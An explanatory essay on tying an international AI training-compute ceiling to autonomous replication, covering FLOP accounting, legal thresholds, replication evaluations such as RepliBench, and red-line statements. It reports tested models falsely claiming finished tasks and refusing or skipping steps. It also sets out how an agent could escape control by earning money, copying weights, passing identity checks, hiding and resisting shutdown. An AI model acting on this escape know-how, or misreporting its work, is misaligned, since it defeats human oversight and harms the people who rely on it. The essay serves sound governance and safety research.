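# Autonomous Replication as the Line for an International Limit on AI Training Compute

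## The capability, the ceiling and why the two are joined

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to fund itself, copy itself to new machines, adapt to obstacles and persist without human support. A compute ceiling is an agreed amount of computation above which no one may train an AI model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) are draft treaties centred on such a ceiling. One way to set the ceiling is to estimate how much computation would produce a model capable of ARA and choose a lower amount. The argument for this is that people may be unable to switch off a model that can keep itself running.

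### What running without people would involve

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model, which is called inference. Copying a model therefore means copying the file and starting inference somewhere else. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Publication is hard to undo, and Scher and colleagues concede that even their treaty could not stop people from using weights already released.

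By itself, a model only turns text into more text. To act, it needs scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop of planning and acting. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers train the model further, either on worked examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). This later stage is called post-training.

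In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, Wijk (2023), a researcher at the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), lists what a model would have to do to survive alone. The agent must first earn more than it spends on computing, perhaps through freelance work or cybercrime. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) gives the example of a chip that rents for a dollar an hour, which the agent must continuously earn back. If it can, each copy pays for itself, and any surplus pays for more copies. The agent must then rent the machines, install its weights and scaffolding on them, and fix any problems that arise during installation. It must cope when a website it relied on closes or a cloud provider blocks its software. It must also stay hidden or withstand attempts to shut it down.

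Self-replication, the narrower ability to set up a working copy of oneself on another machine, covers only the middle of that list. A model might manage it in a laboratory, where the experimenters supply the weights and a spare machine, but fail outside because it has no income. An agent can also be capable of ARA without being a "rogue agent", which is an agent that no person or organisation controls. A company could, for example, run a capable agent under supervision.

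### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

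For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six comes from the work done per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

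6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are sparse, or "mixture-of-experts", and use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, N should be the number of parameters used for a given token, called active parameters. A sparse model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is less than the 70-billion-parameter model needs, although the sparse model's file is more than eight times as large.

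A limit on compute can therefore rule out a smaller model while allowing a larger one, even when both are dense. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took less compute, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

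A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. In the European Commission's example, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This method matters for a treaty because an outsider can use it. Heim and Koessler list as one advantage of compute that a third party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check a developer's total without learning how the model works. The method also relates large totals to hardware and time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

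There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to add it up. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. In distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, it leaves out the larger model's training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for preventing the development of superhuman AI, includes that training too. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added only about one per cent; developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. These choices matter little if a developer that crosses the line only has to report to a regulator. Under a ceiling they help decide how strong a lawful model can be, because the Commission's rule would let a developer distil an existing very large model into a small one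 and declare only the small model's training.

### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid

All the lines governments have drawn so far trigger duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The developer may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties lapse.

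California's threshold is ten times higher. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as such a risk if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This is fairly close to the worry about ARA, but the bill still addresses it through disclosure.

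The 2023 US executive order on AI also used 10^26. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs, with that figure as the provisional threshold (Federal Register, 2023). Heim and Koessler describe a parallel duty on developers to notify the government of their own large runs. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

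A ceiling prohibits training runs above it instead of requiring developers to report them. No government has enacted a ceiling of the kind proposed here. The proposals usually include a lower threshold that triggers duties such as reporting, so that an authority can monitor runs that come close to the ceiling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the line | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
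| 10^21 | Miotti, draft treaty | Regulation and safeguards |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Prior approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | European Commission, guidelines | Basic documentation and copyright duties |
| 10^24 | Miotti; Scher and colleagues | **Forbidden** |
| 10^25 | European Commission, AI Act | Notification, testing, incident reports, security |
| 10^25 | *Keep the Future Human*, example | Registration |
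| 10^26 | California Legislature, SB 53 | Publication and incident reports |
| 10^26 | Federal Register, 2023 US order (revoked) | Reports to the government |
| 10^27 | *Keep the Future Human*, example | **Forbidden** |

The model in the worked example, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under both treaty drafts. In Europe its provider would normally have only the basic duties, and in California the model would fall below the threshold. The proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, even though their proponents have much the same fear of superhuman AI.

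Mistakes are more serious under a ceiling than under a duty line. If a duty line catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing and can contest the classification. A ceiling stops the same model from being trained, so nobody learns that it would have been harmless. The EU can still designate a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, whereas a treaty that relies on its ceiling has little to fall back on except monitoring below it. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and add that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ends up needing. Their case for counting compute is among the most thorough available, but it supports this lower-stakes use. Advocates of a ceiling have to argue separately that such a crude measure can justify a prohibition.

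### Why tie the number to a capability

Proponents of a ceiling mostly concede that compute is a stand-in for capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they use compute because no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before a training run. A developer knows roughly how many parameters, tokens and chips it intends to use, but has to test the model afterwards to find out what it can do.

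Scaling laws, the measured relation between compute and a model's average prediction error, narrow that gap but don't close it. The error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose smaller versions scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, someone planning a training run still has to guess how much compute will produce a usable skill.

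For many capabilities, a developer can wait until a model is trained, test it, and withhold it if the result is alarming. This works poorly for ARA, because by the time a test comes back positive, the weights exist and someone can steal or publish them, and the capability itself is the ability to escape human control and avoid being brought back under it. A rule that applies before training starts is therefore attractive.

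The capability provides a reason for the compute limit. A government that gives up an economic advantage will want to know what it gains by stopping at 10^24 or 10^27, and the limit cannot be justified by the number alone. A negotiator can answer that the limit is below the point where a model could survive without us, and an evaluator can, at least in principle, test that claim.

The proposal requires a ceiling below C*, the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone could build a system capable of ARA, using the best methods and scaffolding available at the time. C* is based on the best anyone could do because a single success may be enough. It falls from year to year as algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti's draft therefore provides for regular reviews, on the expectation that its thresholds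 will have to come down. Better scaffolding could also lower C*, and could make a capped model (one trained under the ceiling) capable of ARA after it is already in circulation. If no one can estimate C*, or if it has already dropped below the compute used to train open-weight models, the ceiling can no longer be tied to the capability.

Those who want the ceiling set below ARA argue that no one could reverse the emergence of agents able to earn money and copy themselves. Segerie calls for a non-proliferation treaty for this reason but doesn't name a compute figure. Scher and colleagues want a low ceiling that does not depend on any single capability and leaves a margin for progress in algorithms. A sceptic commenting on Segerie's essay thinks ARA is the wrong target, because rogue agents would be hunted and short of computing power, while people would be handing far more sensitive work to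 other models that might be just as untrustworthy. Others object to limiting training compute at all, since better algorithms and scaffolding can make a model more capable without increasing the compute that a treaty counts.

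## How evaluators have defined and tested autonomous replication

A ceiling set below autonomous replication needs a definition of the capability that a tester can apply. Wijk's 2023 essay gives an unusually full one. Wijk offered it as a rough personal attempt and asked readers whether it set the bar too early or too late. Later tests overlap with much of it, though some have a different starting point.

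### Wijk's threshold

Wijk's definition assumes that the system, meaning a model with its scaffolding and any fine-tuning, has already left its developer and is running in an unmonitored data centre. It has a virtual machine for writing code and storing files, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffolding, and some money. To meet the definition, it must pay for and create replicas of itself without help, and become "plausibly resilient to opposition".

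Wijk lists similar steps, from earning money to adapting to obstacles, but adds that the system must combine them so that each replica starts with roughly the resources the original had. A system that spent its starting money on three copies, all of which then ran out of funds, would not qualify.

Wijk would count a system as resilient if it could either stay hard to detect or get computing power from sources varied enough that no single company or country could cut it off. Wijk admits to knowing little about whether either ability would be enough, and calls the choice extremely conservative, which in this field means tending to raise the alarm early.

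No laboratory can establish whether a system would really escape a determined search or build up billions of dollars. Wijk therefore makes four simplifying assumptions:

- If a system can go from one copy to a few, the tester assumes that it could go on to many.
- Its resistance to being shut down only has to be plausible.
- It has to cope with the changes a year might bring, such as a website closing or a couple of banks tightening their checks, but not with upheavals such as biometric proof of identity for everything people do online.
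- Where a real trial would be dangerous or impractical, the tester assumes circumstances that favour the system.

All four make the definition easier to meet, so a system could meet it in a laboratory and still fail outside. For a treaty this is the safer kind of error, because an estimate of C*, the least compute that could produce ARA, would be too low rather than too high. For the assumption about change, Wijk's rough guide is that the system should survive any change that would cost society well under $1 billion. The definition therefore takes existing defences more or less as given, and governments could raise C* without changing any model, by spending heavily on making banks and cloud companies harder to fool.

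Even with these assumptions, a full assessment would be expensive and depend on many judgement calls. Wijk sketched smaller tasks to stand in for it and sorted them by difficulty. Nearly necessary tasks are those that almost any system capable of ARA should manage, such as opening email and cloud-computing accounts, installing a small open-weight model called GPT-J on a rented server, and fixing a minor bug in the system's own web-browsing tool. Passing all of them would be far from proof of ARA, because none requires the system to make money or overcome a serious obstacle.

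Borderline tasks are harder, and a system capable of ARA might fail some of them but find another way. One is to build a website with bookings and payments to a client's specification, based on an advertisement that offered about $2,000. Another is to run a 30-billion-parameter model across eight chips because it is too large for one. A third is to train a small image-recognition model to spot circles in noisy pictures. Wijk thinks success at even a few borderline tasks could justify a closer investigation, and suggests that a developer could commit to never training a model that can pass, say, half of them. This would set a ceiling on capabilities, but the developer could not check whether a model exceeded it until the model existed.

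The software tasks on Wijk's list are now of little use for judging which systems are close to ARA. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level AI researcher, but added that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently. A model anywhere near that level can complete a task like installing GPT-J. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns money, identity checks and opposition.

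### The 2023 pilot

Wijk's essay drew on a first round of tests by the same group. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks relevant to ARA. One task was to write a new language-model agent that ran on OpenAI's paid service. Another was to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. The tasks covered separate skills, and none required an agent to replicate from start to finish.

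The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. One of their weaknesses was checking facts. Wijk mentions that systems of the time generally failed badly at telling current information from stale, for example when looking up the email addresses of recently hired employees. The failures only partly reassured Kinniment and colleagues, who expected that fine-tuning could make the same models much more competent and did not think their tests could rule out ARA in the next generation.

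An agent can copy itself without copying the model's weights, as the task of writing a new agent on OpenAI's service suggests. It can duplicate its scaffolding and buy the model's outputs from a provider. If only one company runs the model, that company can stop all such copies by closing their accounts. If the model is open-weight, many hosting firms can sell access to it, and stopping the copies would require all of them to refuse service.

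### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much larger set of tests in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench* (2025), started from the outcome and worked backwards. They adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to the events that must combine to cause it. This gave them four domains:

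- obtaining resources, meaning money and computing power;
- obtaining weights, by copying them out of a controlled environment;
- replicating onto compute, by getting a working copy to run on new machines;
- persistence, by keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

Wijk's definition assumes the system already has its weights, whereas this one requires the system to obtain them. The requirement is appropriate for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the difficulty of getting the weights out is a real barrier. Wijk's version is appropriate for an open-weight model, which has no such barrier. Poor scores in the weights domain are therefore no reassurance about a capped model that its developer has published.

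The four domains contain 86 tasks in 20 families, with easier and harder variants. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud-computing account and goes through simulated verification by email and text message. In another, called Recursive Replication, it deploys copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers check whether a copy can then do the same. The AI Security Institute ran the tasks in a sealed-off environment and, where possible, used imitations of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

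The benchmark scores models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

A model scores 50 per cent on pass@10 if it succeeds in about 6.7 per cent of attempts, or one in 15. Whether this measure is too generous depends on the step. An agent that writes a faulty installation script loses a little time and can try again. An agent that fails an identity check may lose the account, and one that reveals its location may not get another attempt.

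Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models that Black and colleagues tested. It scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose machines of a suitable size, handle cryptocurrency, and copy weights out of an environment with simple security. They also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

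The models failed completely at "know your customer" checks, which require new clients of banks and similar firms to prove their identity. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would find it hard to use the ordinary financial system without human accomplices, but it expected scores to rise soon because image generation had improved since the tests. The models also struggled to get weights past more realistic defences and to set up agents from scratch that would keep running reliably.

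All four domains in the fault tree are necessary for ARA, so one persistent failure can block the whole process, and success on 15 of 20 families does not mean a model is three-quarters of the way there. For the same reason, the institute infers only that a model that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously; a model that can perform them all might still fail at the complete process. Even this inference is uncertain, because a person could open the bank account and the agent might then manage the rest alone. Black and colleagues expected that the capability could soon emerge if models improved in the remaining areas or had human assistance.

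Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute found that some models reported tasks as finished when they had done nothing, some refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated, and some skipped steps, apparently on ethical grounds. A score can therefore understate what the same model would do after fine-tuning to remove these behaviors, and an estimate of C* based on such scores could be too high.

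### Later results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives scores over time for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The strongest models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

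The institute still thought models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of success in each of the four domains, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.6^4) of completing all four in a single attempt. With ten separate attempts at the whole sequence, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a sceptic and a treaty drafter can reach opposite conclusions from the same scores, because the sceptic is considering a single agent that must get everything right and the drafter has to consider every copy of a model that anyone might run.

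The scores measure what models can do when a tester asks them to. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect result would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to unprompted. Whether a model would try unprompted matters less in the debate about a ceiling, since a person could instruct it to replicate. Whether it could succeed in the real world matters more, and this has become harder to assess because the institute's figures run only to the third quarter of 2025 and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable.

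### A ladder of four rungs

Reports of AI systems "replicating themselves" often refer to very different achievements. A four-step ladder helps to keep them apart.

| Rung | What the agent has to do | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying when given access | Start a working copy of itself, using weights and machines that people have made available | Parts of the 2023 pilot; Recursive Replication in *RepliBench* |
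| 2. Gaining access and copying | Get hold of weights or machines that nobody has given it, then start the copy | Weights domain of *RepliBench* |
| 3. Paying for itself | Obtain enough to cover its own upkeep and to equip new copies | Resources domain of *RepliBench*; Wijk's freelance task |
| 4. Surviving opposition | Keep running while companies and governments try to shut it down | None directly; persistence domain of *RepliBench* tests some of the skills |

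Self-replication here covers rungs 1 and 2. ARA requires an agent to combine rungs 1, 3 and 4, and also rung 2 if its developer guards the weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes experiments at Fudan University that belong on rung 1, because the experimenters provided the machine and the weights.

*SOCK* (2025) also grades replication by degree. It is a benchmark of five tasks that a model carries out with ordinary command-line tools. One scale rates how well the model can copy itself, and another rates how well the copying persists across different computing environments. Persistence here means that the copy keeps working when its surroundings change, which is easier than continuing to run when somebody tries to stop it.

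An agent need not master the rungs in order. One that takes over other people's machines has less need to earn money, so strength on rung 2 can make up for weakness on rung 3. A human accomplice can also lend an agent a bank account or a server, removing an obstacle it could not have overcome. An agent's failure on one rung is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, unless the tester has also considered how the agent could get around that rung.

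There is less evidence for the higher rungs. Anyone with a spare server can test rung 1 by checking whether the copy runs. For rung 3, testers can check whether an agent can do a paid job, but making a steady profit would also require it to keep finding clients in competition with people and other agents. Nobody has a direct test of rung 4, and it's difficult to see how there could be one. Testers would have to release an agent and then try to find it and shut it down, and if they failed, they would have created the problem they were studying. Even a safe simulation would depend on guesses about how quickly cloud companies, banks and the police would react.

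Any claim that a model has or has not reached ARA is therefore partly inferred from the lower rungs. A treaty could avoid some of this uncertainty by setting the line at a lower rung, but this would make the limit stricter. A line at rung 1 would come too late, because models had already reached that rung in the Fudan experiments.

### How company policies have changed

Some AI companies tried to use autonomous replication as a threshold before anyone linked it to a treaty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules, ties stronger safeguards to more capable models and groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the first version, from September 2023, one trigger for the third level was that a model "shows early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

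The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed the capability from a trigger to a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The company described these tasks as possible precursors to autonomous replication or to automated AI research. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically bring the third level into force.

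Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen the trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for third-level safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on LessWrong, called the change unsettling and complained that the company had not explained its reasoning. The changelog does contain a brief explanation, but it gives a conclusion without the analysis behind it. The explanation also applies only to early signs of the capability, leaving open whether a model that had fully reached Wijk's threshold would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's revised policy still named self-funding copies in "hard-to-shut-down operations" as a danger to prepare for.

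Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy also shows how much a result can depend on the tester. The company acknowledged that it had replaced the policy's original placeholder autonomy tasks with others it considered a stronger assessment, and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but under a treaty, another government would probably want to check that for itself.

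Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds, and autonomous replication is not among them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically speed up research in important fields, though for now this is measured only in AI research. The fourth covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where people rely heavily on the systems, and the systems have access to sensitive assets and could use this position for sabotage. The changelog includes no specific reason for leaving out replication.

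The threshold for misaligned systems is the nearest successor, but it describes a different danger. In the near term, Anthropic expects it to apply mostly to models that work inside AI companies and might tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. Such a model would not need to earn money or rent a server, because the company would already be running it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reflects the same shift by listing misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first threat under autonomy.

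OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, listed model autonomy among the risks the company tracked. A 2025 revision placed autonomous replication and adaptation in a "research category", for capabilities that the company studies but has not set formal thresholds for, as it does for tracked categories. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in its February 2025 revision, which added levels for models whose reasoning might help them undermine human control.

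These decisions are weak evidence about how dangerous ARA would be. The companies were choosing what should oblige them to spend money on safeguards, and they had commercial reasons to avoid triggers that their next models might set off. Their experience is better evidence of how hard it is to write a capability into a rule. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice between February and July 2026, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Counting minor updates, the company issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Its own board could authorize these changes, but states that had tied a compute ceiling to a capability would have to negotiate each change of definition with one another.

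## The case for setting the ceiling below autonomous replication

The case for a ceiling below ARA has to be assembled from parts, because nobody appears to have published it whole. Segerie's 2024 essay argues that ARA would be a point of no return but proposes no limit on compute. Miotti's draft treaty proposes such a limit without mentioning replication. Combined, and put as strongly as possible, the argument has five premises:

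1. People cannot recall a model that can sustain itself.
2. Once such a model is loose, rules on developers and deployment no longer restrain it.
3. Training compute is what an outsider can check before a model exists.
4. Some amount of compute is safely below what anyone would need to build such a model.
5. Preventing such a model is worth more than what developers could achieve by training above that amount.

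If all five are true, governments should set the ceiling at the amount in premise 4.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 requires that new copies appear at least as fast as people remove old ones, or that a few survive where nobody looks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that once a model can replicate reliably, monitoring its use and shutting down servers stop working. The word "reliably" matters, because an agent that needed luck at every step would give people time to respond. According to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), Anthropic warned in October 2026 that models might be only months away from spreading to devices such as televisions and smart ovens, which would make them hard to stop.

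Recall can also fail if people shut down every running copy but can't withdraw the weights from circulation, because anyone could then start the agent again. This makes premise 1 easier to defend for open-weight models than for a model that escaped from a company's servers and left only a few copies behind.

Premise 2 is that existing rules place duties on somebody, such as a provider who must test a model or a developer who must report an incident, but a rogue agent has no provider. Governments could still give orders to the cloud companies, banks and network operators the agent depends on. The premise therefore holds only if those companies cannot tell the agent from an ordinary customer, or if enough of them operate where cooperating governments have no authority.

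Tests before release would also be less useful, because an agent might improve after it got out. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes leaked agents that acquire resources, keep improving themselves and become extremely dangerous only after months or years. A regulator who had correctly judged such a model harmless at release would not be able to reassess it later.

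Advocates defend premise 3 by contrasting software with hardware. As Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human*, software crosses borders at almost no cost, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and come from a handful of companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that Miotti and others prefer training compute to parameter count because compute is easier to monitor.

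An inspector can use the number and peak speed of a developer's chips to work out the earliest date the developer could cross the ceiling, even though nobody can measure the compute of a run that has not happened. Knowing this date is enough for the premise, provided the inspector knows about all the chips and the total includes every computation that makes the model more capable.

Premise 4 has to stay true as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to build a model capable of ARA is C* today and falls by a factor of g each year. If governments review the ceiling every T years, the ceiling L must satisfy

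L < C* / g^T.

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a ceiling reviewed annually would have to start below 40 per cent of C*, and a tenfold margin would last about two and a half years.

A review can lower the limit for future training runs, but it can't recall models trained under the earlier limit whose weights are already public. The ceiling therefore needs a second margin for capabilities that better scaffolding may later add to those models, and that margin has to last beyond any review date.

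Premise 5 is partly a value judgement. A ceiling would forbid many models that would never have escaped, including some that could have been useful in medicine or science. That loss is justified only if ARA is very dangerous in itself, which sceptics dispute, and if less restrictive measures would be inadequate. Clymer and colleagues propose some for developers, including security strong enough to stop thieves and AI systems from taking the weights, and tools to detect agents that misuse a company's chips. Such measures could work as long as a company doesn't publish its weights.

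### Segerie's point of no return

Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), expects AI to be beneficial on the whole until shortly before it is too late to stop. Useful and harmful applications grow together, people come to rely on capable agents, and developers keep racing because the results so far have been good. Segerie therefore wants a treaty before ARA arrives and doubts that people will learn from experience in time that they need one. The essay's main stated uncertainty is whether a convincing warning will come before the point of no return.

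Segerie places that point at the moment the weights of a model capable of ARA become public, through open release or a leak. Segerie argues that nobody could then delete the weights, because people would be sharing them on file-sharing networks. Even if every cloud company restarted its machines, the agent could lie dormant on private computers and spread again from any one of them, or somebody could download the model and relaunch it. Switching off the internet would eventually starve cities, because their food supply depends on it.

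The claim about the file is hard to dispute, but a file that nobody can delete doesn't guarantee a large population of agents, since every running copy needs a machine and an income. Segerie grants that the number of agents would probably level off, and that people might manage to stop early versions that copied themselves but adapted poorly. Segerie compares the remaining agents to an endemic virus, which persists at some level because nobody can eradicate it.

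Segerie worries more about how such a population would change. Copies that hide well, resist shutdown and gather resources would leave more copies than those that don't. Over many rounds, this would favour agents that are more capable and whose goals include their own survival, whatever the first agent's goals were. Humans would end up competing with them for energy and space. Segerie puts the chance that fully adaptive ARA would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 per cent. Segerie fears the next generation of such agents more than the first, and does not predict that the first would kill everyone.

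This kind of selection requires differences that copies pass on. Copies of a weights file are identical, so the differences would have to come from agents that fine-tune themselves, rewrite their scaffolding or give their copies new instructions. Segerie's argument is therefore stronger for agents that can do some AI research than for agents that can only install themselves and pay for computing.

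Segerie concludes that a nonproliferation treaty should be among the first things AI safety advocates propose, but does not set out its terms. Nonproliferation ordinarily limits who may hold something dangerous. For AI, this could mean banning the publication of certain weights and requiring companies to guard them. A compute ceiling goes further, because it forbids everyone, including the most careful company or government, from making such a model. To justify a ceiling on nonproliferation grounds, an advocate has to add that someone will eventually leak or steal any weights that exist. Segerie mentions leaks but doesn't argue that they are inevitable.

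One remark in the essay, however, counts against a ceiling. Segerie thought open-weight developers were a bit behind on compute but less so on techniques, and was most worried about the possibility that data or technique is the real bottleneck. If so, a limit on compute would not keep ARA out of reach.

### Self-replication as a red line

Several international statements name self-replication as a red line, meaning something that no AI system should be allowed to do or be capable of. The best known is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western experts signed in Beijing in March 2024 at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", it rules out any AI system being "able to copy or improve itself" unless people have explicitly approved this and given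 "assistance". The rule applies to exact copies and also to new systems at least as capable as the original. The other four red lines concern power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, also signed, as did Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. The statement was not binding, and the newsletter noted that neither company had committed itself to anything.

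The words "able to" make this a limit on capability, so a model could breach it without trying to escape. The Beijing wording sets a much lower threshold than ARA, because a system can meet it without being able to earn money or survive opposition. On a literal reading, the models in the Fudan experiments may already have crossed the line, depending on whether researchers who supply a machine and the weights are giving "assistance". Clymer and colleagues, several of them from the Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues, concede that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

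The Beijing signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", a milder use of compute than a ceiling. They also wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the next meeting in Venice, repeated this demand. Under this approach, a developer could train a model of any size if its safety case was good enough.

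Governments used similar language at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, when they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", as quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The passage does not prohibit ARA.

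A broader appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, followed in September 2025, with Segerie as a lead organiser. It urges governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but does not specify the lines. The campaign's website offers examples, including a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations support the call, among them Hinton, Bengio, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Because the organisers stress that the campaign endorses no specific red line, these signatures are evidence of support for international limits in general but only weak evidence of support for this one.

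Replication has since become less prominent. The July 2025 Shanghai meeting focused on deception, though it also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", according to IDAIS. The 2026 London declaration is mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control as one of the challenges ahead, according to the summary in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

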